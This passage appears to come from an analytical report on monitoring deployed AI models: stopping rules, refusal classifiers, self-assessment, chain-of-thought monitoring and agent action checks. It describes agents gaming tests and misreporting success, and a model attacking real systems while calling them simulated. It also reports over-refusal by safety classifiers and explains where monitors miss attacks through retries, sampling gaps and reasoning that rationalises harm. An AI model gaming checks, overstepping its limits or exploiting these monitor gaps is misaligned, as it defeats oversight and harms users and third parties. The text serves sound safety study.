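The rule above treats each decision as final, but a monitor that lets a response continue can still stop it later. Suppose L is 4 times C, so the threshold is 0.2, and the current estimate is 0.30. The rule says to stop, at an expected cost of 0.70 × C. Now suppose the next sentence will raise the estimate to 0.90 with probability 0.25 and lower it to 0.10 with probability 0.75. If the monitor waits, it will stop in the first case, at a cost of 0.10 × C, and continue in the second, at a cost of 0.10 × 4C. The average is

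0.25 × 0.10C + 0.75 × 0.40C = 0.325C

Waiting therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.375 × C, more than half the expected loss from stopping immediately. This assumes that the next sentence stays hidden until the monitor has read it. If the user sees it at once, some of the harm may already be done in the cases where the estimate rises. If h is the share of the harm that the sentence contains, showing it at once adds 0.25 × 0.90 × h × 4C, or 0.9h × C, to the expected loss from waiting. Waiting is still better than stopping immediately if h is below about 0.42. Waiting would make sense for the first steps of a long recipe, but not for an address that fits into one sentence.

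More text helps the monitor only if it could change the decision. Suppose the next sentence would move the estimate from 0.30 to either 0.25 or 0.35, with equal probability. Both are above the threshold, so the monitor would stop either way, and the expected cost remains 0.70 × C. Standard phrases that harmful and harmless responses share also cannot change the decision, and neither can any further text if the verdict depends on facts outside the exchange.

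With a hidden buffer, the best time to decide is usually just before the oldest hidden token is due to appear. Until then, the monitor can keep reading without exposing any hidden text to the user, and an ideal monitor can only benefit from the extra text. The length of the buffer determines how much evidence the monitor gets, and it delays the user once, at the start of the response.

### What a customer sees after a stop

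According to Claude's developer documentation, Anthropic reports a refusal as a normal, successful response, whether it comes before or during the output. Software that checks only for error codes will therefore not detect the refusal.

After a refusal, Anthropic advises developers to remove or reword the turn that triggered it, because the refusals will otherwise continue. Sending the same request to the same model again usually leads to another refusal. Trying a different model is more promising, and customers can have Anthropic's servers switch models automatically. Either Anthropic chooses the substitute according to the policy area, or the customer lists up to three models to try in order.

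If the refusal comes before any output, the user waits through the failed attempt and then reads an answer from the second model. If it comes midway through a streamed response, the second model continues from the partial text, so honest users don't lose what they have read. But if the alarm was correct, the text that led to the stop remains on the screen, and the second model receives it as context. Without streaming, the servers drop the partial text and the second model starts over. The general advice to discard partial text is therefore mainly for developers who handle refusals themselves.

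A false alarm can affect more than one answer. For about an hour after a switch, the servers keep a record of which model took over and usually send later turns of the conversation straight to it. This avoids paying for attempts that the classifier would probably block again, but one false alarm can leave the user with a weaker model for the rest of a session. If the classifier interrupted the first model midway, the customer also pays for both attempts. C should include both effects.

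### The complaints about Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with unusually sensitive classifiers. When these detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or possible distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one), the request went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and users were notified. Anthropic warned at launch that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests, but reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Dianne Penn, a product head at the company, called the safeguards "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

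The interruptions were unevenly distributed, which the average did not show. The Verge, a technology news site, found that Fable 5 would not explain cell membranes, mitochondria, the causes of hay fever or how asthma drugs work, according to IT之家's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), a Chinese news report. Opus 4.8 answered most of these questions in full. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable to help rewrite a genomics program in another programming language. The classifier flagged the request immediately, although the task was software engineering.

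The stopping rule helps explain these choices. Anthropic thought that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, so L was very large, and the switch to Opus kept C fairly low. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch, and argues that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. A student asking about mitochondria lost little by getting an answer from Opus, but C was not low for a biologist who needed the stronger model and could hardly use it for work.

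As another safeguard, Anthropic weakened Fable's answer without telling the user when a request concerned the development of frontier language models. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). One possible reason for secrecy is that a visible refusal helps attackers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) cites an attack that keeps changing a prompt according to whether the classifier flags it. But honest users cannot report a mistaken refusal unless they know about it. Without their reports, the essay argues, Anthropic would have less information and less incentive to make the classifier more precise. Safety researchers whose work resembled the restricted kind could not tell whether a poor answer was deliberate.

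Anthropic ended the secrecy within two days. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said that visible safeguards need more time because people can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. It had made the safeguards invisible so that it could release the model quickly, and called this "the wrong tradeoff". Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* points out that the restriction remained. Flagged requests now went to Opus 4.8 with a notice.

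US export controls then took Fable offline on 12 June. It returned on 1 July with a new classifier that could cause more false positives, as Montti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. Anthropic explained that its cybersecurity classifiers have a "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks as a precaution. The margin was wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. In effect, Anthropic chose a low threshold for p. It blocked a large share of low-risk work, such as scanning public systems, and accepted that it would sometimes block ordinary debugging too.

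In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and generated new training data. In its tests, the number of biology requests that went to a weaker model fell by about 85%. The drop was largest for everyday questions about health and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology.

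Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no figures for how many the classifier misses. A classifier that better distinguishes harmless from dangerous biology can reduce false alarms without missing more attacks. A narrower safety margin also reduces false alarms, but lets more dangerous requests through. The announcement describes both changes, and the 85% figure alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

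By September, Anthropic had measured few enough false positives in biology to charge for requests refused before any output. It says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 100,000 refused requests of 2,000 tokens each would cost $2,000, which might deter a hobbyist but is unlikely to deter a well-funded group. Honest users are also charged when their requests are wrongly refused. Anthropic refers to low "volumes" of false positives, but a low volume across all traffic could still be a large share of the refusals that biologists receive.

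Complaints continued in November, mostly about machine learning research. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) quotes a developer who accused Claude models of sabotaging such work at every stage. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research while the model is running, but had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills during training. Such a limit raises no flag when it affects an answer, so users cannot tell it apart from an ordinary mistake or a hidden intervention.

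### Rewriting instead of stopping

A monitor can also make the model go back and try again. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that always hides the newest 40 tokens. After every 20 tokens, a classifier judges the request and the response so far. If it finds harm, the system deletes the hidden tokens, resets the model to its state 40 tokens earlier and has it write a replacement. It makes up to five attempts.

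Simply redrawing deleted tokens helps little. In a test of CARE with Qwen2.5 7B on BeaverTails, a safety benchmark, an automatic classifier judged 12.3% of responses harmful without any intervention and 10.1% harmful with deletion and redrawing. The request and the earlier text remain the same, so a model that was likely to continue harmfully is likely to do so again.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that harmful text gets past the classifier. Suppose 95% of continuations are harmful, and the classifier misses 10% of those and passes every harmless one. Each attempt then has a 9.5% chance of producing harmful text that passes and a 5% chance of producing harmless text. If the system retries until something passes, the result is harmful about two-thirds of the time. If it stopped at the first flag, it would return harmful text only 9.5% of the time.

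CARE therefore changes what the model reads before it tries again. It shows the model the request and its own response, and asks for a brief self-criticism that begins "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The self-criticism fills the empty buffer and steers the rest of the response. This reduced the share of harmful responses to 4.5%. The opening phrase alone reduced it to 6.1%, and the instruction to reflect, without the phrase, reduced it to 5.8%.

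The researchers measured quality by how often a judge model preferred a response to one from GPT-4o. The self-criticism method scored 56%, compared with 58% for simple redrawing. They also tried contrastive decoding, which lowers the probability of tokens that a deliberately unsafe model favours. When they applied it at full strength to every token, 6.6% of responses were harmful and quality fell to almost zero. When they applied it only after the classifier had found harm, 4.6% were harmful and quality was about 50%. Most of the loss in quality came from altering text that needed no correction.

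Users waited for an average of 57 tokens, including the initial 40, or 1.1 seconds at 50 tokens a second. Ordinary users would probably wait less, because fewer of their responses would need rewriting. Added delay reduced harmful responses more when it came from a longer buffer than from more attempts. With one attempt and longer buffers, the share of harmful responses fell to about 1% at an average wait of 120 tokens, or 2.4 seconds. With a 20-token buffer and more attempts, it levelled off at around 4.5%. Quality declined gradually in both cases.

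A version that uses less compute stops checking after the first alarm and applies the correction to everything that follows. With contrastive decoding at full strength, it reduced the average wait from 58 to 40 tokens and the share of harmful responses from 4.6% to 3.5%, but quality fell from 50% to 45%. After a false alarm, the correction would degrade the rest of a harmless answer.

In the full version, a false alarm causes a short pause and perhaps an odd apology in the middle of a harmless answer. The paper describes the process as invisible to the user, but the self-criticism becomes part of the response. C is still much smaller than when the user loses the answer, so an operator could set a lower threshold for rewriting than for stopping. However, rewriting cannot remove harmful text that has already left the buffer. If the classifier detects a dangerous procedure only after 100 tokens,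 the user has already seen the first 60.

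## What is checked after the response is complete

A review after delivery can no longer withhold the response, but it can use the complete text, more computing time and the user's other conversations. It comes too late if the response gave the user a stranger's address, but it may still prevent most of the harm if the user is only a few answers into a long weapons project or a fraud.

An operator who finds misuse can have a person read the conversation and then ban the account. A milder option is to disable one tool for that account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes this as a precaution against spammers who use the model to operate a computer. The operator can also retrain the live classifiers on the attacks they missed, and warn the authorities and other companies.

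### Slower classifiers behind the live ones

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an early system of this kind. While the Constitutional Classifiers blocked help with weapons of mass destruction in real time, more powerful classifiers checked conversations offline. The offline classifiers could be more accurate because no user was waiting and they could use more computing power. They were mainly meant to find jailbreaks that people were already using against the real-time classifiers.

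The plan relied on Anthropic's expectation that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build such a weapon, so a review that comes a day late could still interrupt the project. Suppose the project needs 60 answers and the offline classifier catches one harmful exchange in ten. If its errors are independent, the chance that it misses all of the first 20 exchanges is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. In practice the chance would be higher, because a jailbreak that gets past the classifier once will probably get past it again.

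Breaking the live classifiers also takes time, which gives a later review more chance to notice the attempt. In Anthropic's public challenge, 339 participants got past the classifiers on the first question, and four of them got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. After getting seven answers, they still needed at least three more hours to get the eighth.

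Anthropic expected that in many cases it could adjust its classifiers within one to ten days of finding a jailbreak, but fixing a basic weakness in the design could take weeks or months. The company acknowledged that its safeguards gave less protection where a small amount of guidance would be enough to cause harm. Review after the response is complete also gives less protection in those cases.

Sometimes a later review is the first check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic later searched the affected conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had written in them and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts chosen at random, and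 found no clear misuse. The search came too late to prevent harm, but it gave Anthropic some evidence about whether harm had occurred. To estimate what Sonnet 5 had missed, staff would have needed to read a sample of the transcripts it had not flagged.

### How Claude assesses its own conversations

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues introduced self-assessment, in which the model that answered the user also reviews the conversation. Claude first responds as usual. The system then appends a short instruction, along the lines of "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation", and Claude writes a brief report in reply. The report states

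- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
- what kind of harm it involves
- how urgently a person should review it
- whether Claude refused
- what led to the assessment, in one sentence

In the earlier example of the stranger's address, the report might record a privacy violation, a moderate priority and no refusal, and explain that the user asked for a private person's address and received it. The user sees neither the instruction nor the report, and the system leaves both out of the rest of the conversation, according to the Chinese news article *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (凤凰网, 2026).

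Self-assessment takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. For each token, every layer of a language model computes lists of numbers called keys and values, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. The server keeps them in memory, in the KV cache. When the response ends, the cache covers the entire conversation, so Claude only has to process the instruction and write the report.

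An exchange of average length in Sharma and colleagues' sample has about 19,930 tokens, and a separate classifier would have to read all of them. If the instruction takes 50 tokens and the report 10, self-assessment processes 60 new tokens, or 0.3% as many. The report length of about 10 tokens comes from 凤凰网 and probably leaves out the one-sentence reason. On real traffic, self-assessment added less than 2% to the computing needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers.

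Anthropic trained Claude for this task in two steps. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote model assessments for Claude to imitate. With a_1 to a_n for the tokens of an assessment, the usual loss for this kind of training is

L = −Σ log P(a_i | conversation, instruction, a_1 … a_(i−1))

The sum covers only the assessment. Claude uses the user's harmful request and its own answer to predict the assessment, but the training does not reward it for reproducing either. Claude can therefore learn from harmful conversations without learning to write harmful answers.

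The second step was reinforcement learning, which rewarded Claude for using the correct format, recognising violations, naming the right category and subcategory, correctly reporting whether it had refused, and giving a priority close to the stronger model's.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. In a test of four model sizes, recall at the same false positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. Self-assessment can improve with each new Claude model, without the retraining or replacement that a separate classifier needs in order to improve.

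Claude also detected kinds of misuse that were missing from its training for this task. The researchers removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, then tested Claude on the missing category. Recall hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% to 90% or above. Claude could presumably already identify fraud, so the training mainly had to teach it how to report it.

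The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it does not count harm that both missed. 凤凰网 notes that Claude inherits the blind spots of the model that taught it. Harm is also rare, so most flags will be wrong even at a 1% false positive rate. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, only about 7% of flags will be correct. That would be unacceptable in a monitor that blocked every flagged response, but it is less of a problem for later review because the priority scores help staff decide which conversations to read first.

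### Can a model judge an answer it was talked into giving?

One model cannot use another's KV cache, so the saving depends on Claude reviewing its own conversations. In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O’Shei (2026) argues that this self-review is circular. A jailbreak whose pretext got the model to help may also mislead the same model when it reviews the conversation. A separate exchange classifier reads the same jailbreak, but as text to judge rather than instructions it has already followed.

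This worry has some support from a study of "self-jailbreaking" in models trained to reason about mathematics or code, whose abstract Schneier (2026) quotes in *Research on Models Engaging in Genie-Like Behavior*. If asked how to steal credit card details from a shop, such a model might assume, without being told so, that the user is a security professional. After reasoning this way, the models seemed to regard the request as less harmful. The study covered open models such as Phi-4-mini-reasoning, and a little safety training was enough to keep them safe. Claude's training for self-assessment could have a similar effect.

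Other evidence suggests that a model can agree to help and still recognise harm. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that models often answered requests that they had correctly identified as harmful. Claude 3.7 did so in up to 30% of cases and Mistral Large in more than 50%. But it may be easier for a model to identify a harmful request when asked directly than to admit harm after a long conversation full of excuses for it.

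When Anthropic's researchers used self-assessment to block attacks live, it reduced the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, so roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded still did. 凤凰网 attributes this to the feedback that attackers get from a visible block. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background, where attackers cannot tell whether it has flagged them. But the result also fits O'Shei's objection, because the successful attackers got Claude to help them and then to report nothing wrong with the conversation.

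The 78% does not settle the matter either, because it appears to include conversations in which Claude refused and so had nothing to excuse. Suppose Claude refused in 80% of the harmful conversations and flagged 90% of those refusals. It would then reach 78% overall even if it flagged only 30% of the conversations in which it had helped. A direct test would use conversations in which a jailbreak had worked. One copy of Claude would assess each conversation from within, as self-assessment does, and another would read it as a transcript. If the first copy flagged fewer conversations, the difference would measure how much Claude excuses itself.

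Self-assessment has had more encouraging results in use. Since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. In one investigation, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September it exposed a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write scripts for romance and investment scams. Claude had apparently helped with at least some of those scripts, so helping did not always stop it from reporting the user, but these cases cannot show how often helping did stop it.

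Misaligned behaviour is harder to check using a model's own assessments, because a model that deceives people in its answers could also lie in its assessments. Researchers have trained models to confess their own faults. Anthropic has also scanned about 481 million past transcripts for misbehaviour by its models, as Stan reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026).

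### Harm spread over many requests

Every night, Anthropic's system groups self-assessment flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to the safety team. This makes a 1% false positive rate much easier to manage. A harmless account with 20 conversations a day would get four or more flags on only about 0.004% of days if the errors were independent. But errors often concentrate on particular users, and a toxicologist whose work resembles misuse might get four flags every day. A large company with 100,000 harmless conversations a day would get about 1,000 flags, so the number of flags is hard to interpret without the account's total traffic.

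Counting flags works only if some conversations look harmful by themselves. Conversations that use a stolen API key (the code that lets software use a customer's account) may not, because each request looks ordinary on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The evidence is in how the requests differ from the customer's normal use.

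Suppose that one key in 10,000 is stolen, and that each request is 1.5 times as likely to come from a thief as from the key's owner, perhaps because of its subject or the time of day. After n independent requests, the odds that the key is stolen are

(1 / 9,999) × 1.5ⁿ

One request raises the probability only from 0.010% to 0.015%, far too little to act on. Thirty requests would raise it to about 95% if they were independent. Real requests are not, since one unusual project can explain all of them, so a monitor would need more than 30 to reach 95%. But if the monitor evaluated each request separately and kept no record of it, the probability would stay at or below 0.015% however many requests the thief made.

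*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes such a theft. The attackers were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. They stole keys for AI services during several break-ins and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity service and continued an attack on a nonprofit. One attacker also kept developing a shop for stolen payment cards that posed as a French police website.

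Some of the group's work resembled legitimate security research. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys, which a researcher might do to warn the apps' developers. Another attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the same attacker had extorted. The targets and the use of the stolen data would reveal the crime more clearly than any single piece of code.

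In one attack, the group took about three hours to turn a single stolen access token into full control of a victim's cloud systems. A nightly review could come too late for that victim, although it might protect the group's next target. As in the report's other cases, Anthropic disrupted the activity and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It also shared information with the authorities and other companies where appropriate.

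Distillation can be even harder to recognise from individual requests, because each one may be an ordinary question that Claude is meant to answer. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), companies that do this often spread their requests over networks of fraudulent accounts. Reviewing one account at a time can miss the campaign. Early evidence suggests that new defences have cut how much data these companies collect by around 90% to 99%.

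An operator has to store requests to compare them over time. With Fable 5, Anthropic began storing conversations for 30 days, which would be long enough to cover the three weeks in the ShinyHunters case. Some banks, hospitals and law firms objected because they handle information that only a few people are allowed to see. In response, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* proposed letting customers store the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026) that the service entered public beta in November.

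Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of each customer's traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen keys. Flags go directly to the customer, whose staff decide whether the misuse is real, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations. This analysis happens after the model responds, and it does not block responses or change how the model behaves.

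This arrangement works well when a key is stolen, because the customer is a victim and can cancel the key. The customer's staff also know which projects are under way, so they can clear many false alarms faster than an outsider could. But if the organisation itself is misusing Claude, the flags go to people who may not want to act on them. Anthropic offers the service only to eligible customers, which may reduce this risk, but follow-up still depends on the customer.

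## Misaligned behaviour behind harmless requests

When harm comes from the model rather than the user, the request is usually ordinary, and blocking it would only prevent useful work. Evidence that something went wrong has to come from the model's reasoning, actions and final report. A monitor still needs to read the request to learn what the user allowed the model to do. Deleting a folder, for example, is harmful if the user asked for a summary of its contents rather than its deletion.

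### One task, stage by stage

Suppose a user tells a coding agent, "Three tests for the date parser fail. Please get them passing." The agent reads the code and tries two repairs that don't work. It then changes the tests to expect the parser's wrong dates, runs them again and reports, "I fixed the date handling, and all tests now pass." In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, agents also changed code covertly.

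In 1,000 hypothetical runs of this task, all ending with the same report, the agent edits the tests in 50. In 30 of those, the tests are wrong and editing them is the right repair. In the other 20, the edit hides a bug.

| What the monitor reads | What it finds | Probability that the agent hid a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An ordinary programming task | 2% |
| Reasoning before the edit | "I can't fix leap years, so I'll change the expected dates" | Close to 100% |
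| The edit, without the reasoning | New expected dates in the tests | 40% |
| Final report alone | "All tests now pass" | 2% |

A capable monitor could work out the correct dates and do better than 40% from the edit alone, but in a large program the correct behaviour is often harder to establish.

Many current models write out their reasoning, also called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. This reasoning is the first part of the response, so the ideal monitor's p_t can change a lot before the model has done anything. An agent alternates between reasoning and acting, so a monitor has another chance to detect misalignment before each action. Users often see only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's account of that report, Anthropic has summarised Claude's reasoning by default since Claude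 Opus 4 to make the model harder to copy. A customer who builds a monitor therefore has less evidence than Anthropic does.

Models don't always write down their reasons. If the agent states its purpose in 16 of the 20 bad runs, a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch those 16. The probability of a hidden bug in each of the other 34 runs with edited tests then falls from 40% to about 12% (4/34), so the four remaining bad runs are harder to find than they would be for a monitor that saw only the edits.

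### What a monitor gains from the reasoning

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines the value of the reasoning as the difference in accuracy between two ideal monitors:

δ = α_CoT − α_Prompt

Here α_CoT is the accuracy of a monitor that reads the request and the reasoning, and α_Prompt is the accuracy of one that reads only the request. In the example, the request-only monitor is right 98% of the time if it always answers that the agent hid nothing. Reading the reasoning as well raises accuracy to 99.6%, so δ is only 1.6 percentage points, even though the share of hidden bugs caught rises from zero to 80%.

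OpenAI uses G-mean², which suits rare misbehaviour better. It multiplies recall by the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly passes. In the example, G-mean² rises from 0 × 1 = 0 to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) introduced 13 evaluations with 24 environments to test how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour. Some evaluations change one thing, such as adding a hint to a question, and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor must identify which one the model used. In the rest, the monitor must predict something the researchers can measure separately, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

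OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that read only actions and final outputs. Giving a monitor more time to think helped more when it could read the reasoning. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it needed more computation. One clear exception was a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, where monitors did very badly.

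Reading the reasoning may matter less for altered tests than for OpenAI's evaluations as a whole. An edited test is visible without the reasoning, but many of the evaluations concern why a model gave an answer, and the output looks the same whether the model copied the answer from a hint or worked it out.

In a 2026 follow-up, OpenAI released datasets and code from the evaluations and added results to the system cards of four models, from o3 to GPT-5.4. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that monitors that read only the actions also did much worse than those that read the reasoning in models that pass text through the same layers several times. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that extra training can make reasoning more informative. On three benchmarks, the training helped both probes and monitors that read the reasoning predict safety-related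 behaviour.

A model's reasoning may be more candid than its answers because developers reward the final answer and try not to reward or punish the reasoning, so the model has little incentive to make its reasoning look good. The model also needs the reasoning to solve hard problems. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that current models have difficulty controlling what they write in their reasoning.

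How candid the model's reasoning is depends on how developers train the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning in a fraction of training runs, which could teach a model to hide its real reasons. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, partly to make this less likely. OpenAI found no material loss of monitorability over two large training runs, but two runs can't rule out a loss at larger scales.

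*Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested six models and found that monitors also frequently flagged harmless reasoning. For example, a coding agent might write, "I could just change the expected dates, but that would hide the bug," and then fix the parser. An operator trying to prevent harm should let this agent continue, but one studying the model's tendencies might want to know that it considered cheating.

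### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test asked Claude to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the outside company that built the tests had mistakenly left the connection open. These requests were less innocent than the one about the date parser, since they asked for a simulated attack, but nobody had asked Claude to attack real organisations.

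In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the repository most Python software is installed from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, it repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

Anthropic at first attributed the attacks to this mistaken belief, but later said it had relied too heavily on Claude's own statements. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the attack and added clearer signs that the systems were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown individual tool results without the earlier context. The researchers concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted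 the evidence in a way that justified continuing.

They then tested whether Anthropic's monitors would have caught three of the incidents. The offline monitor reviews transcripts afterwards and normally reads the model's reasoning. The auto-mode classifier checks actions before they run, without reading the reasoning.

| | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions flagged by the offline monitor, with reasoning | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Enough to flag the incident |
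| Actions flagged by the offline monitor, without reasoning | About 50% | Not reported | None |
| Actions blocked by the auto-mode classifier | 66% | 55% | 7% |

With Mythos 5, the offline monitor accepted the claim that everything was simulated and judged the attack permissible. With the internal research model, the actions alone looked much like a normal exercise. The monitor needed the model's reasoning, where the model had described the harm it noticed.

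An ideal monitor would check the claim "this is a simulation" against the other evidence. A real monitor could judge each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and flag it if either verdict is bad. That would have flagged all three incidents, but it would use more computing and raise more false alarms.

### A pause before every tool call

An agent acts through tool calls. It writes a command, then waits while other software runs it and returns the result. A natural point for a check is just before the command runs, when the classifier can evaluate the complete command and the command hasn't yet changed anything outside the conversation.

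Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check. Claude Code used to ask the user before running commands or changing files, but users approved 93% of the requests, and many paid less attention over time. Auto mode gives most of these decisions to a classifier. It is now the default on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

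Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project folder without a check by the classifier. The edits are exempt because the user can review and undo them with version control. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the folder.

The agent in the date-parser example would therefore alter the tests without any check by the classifier. Even if it made the edit through a shell command, the classifier might allow it, because the classifier mainly targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. So auto mode leaves most test tampering for a reviewer to find, though trying to push the altered tests straight to the main branch, bypassing review, would match one of the blocking rules.

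The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. This keeps the agent from arguing to the classifier that a dangerous action is safe, and keeps hostile instructions on a web page from reaching it. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest such actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested, because it couldn't see that they had given permission.

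The check has two steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first gives a yes-or-no verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it votes to block, it reads the same material again and reasons before deciding.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
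| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second step removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history.

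A harmless job with 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block if the false positive rate is 0.4% and errors are independent. After a block, the job continues, and the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system asks the user to step in, or ends the job if no user is present. The loss from a false alarm, C in the earlier stopping rule, is therefore usually just one retry.

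Retries also give a misbehaving agent more chances to get past the classifier. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, at least one of three attempts gets through 43% of the time. In a small number of reruns, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar, which the classifier usually blocked too. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target after a block.

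Anthropic has since built a stricter classifier for its own test environments. When it detects an escape attempt or unexpected internet access, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. It reliably caught the behaviour in the July incidents, but Anthropic built it after those incidents and with that kind of failure in mind, so this result is weaker evidence of how it would handle a new kind.

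### What Anthropic blocks and what it reviews later

Anthropic does not put a blocking check on everything its own staff do with Claude. It uses auto mode or sandboxes (isolated computing environments) for the most autonomous agents, and it automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. For much of the rest, it relies on offline monitoring, which reviews actions after they happen. According to Anthropic's April 2026 risk report, this suits actions whose effects staff can reverse, or whose harm is small compared with the value of discovering the misbehaviour.

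The August report, as summarised by ai.rud.is, gives the share of internal traffic that the offline monitors read:

| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with reasoning, from common agent software | Response only | 100% |
| Other responses with reasoning and signs of tool use | Response only | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | Request and response | 25% |
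| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Request and response | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Request and response | 0.02% |

A monitor is more likely to see an early step in a long job than the sampling rate suggests, because each new request to the model normally contains the earlier steps. If the coding agent alters the tests and then makes eight further consequential tool calls, a monitor with a 25% sampling rate has a 92% chance of checking at least one of the nine. At 0.2%, a job with 100 calls has only an 18% chance of being checked at all. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

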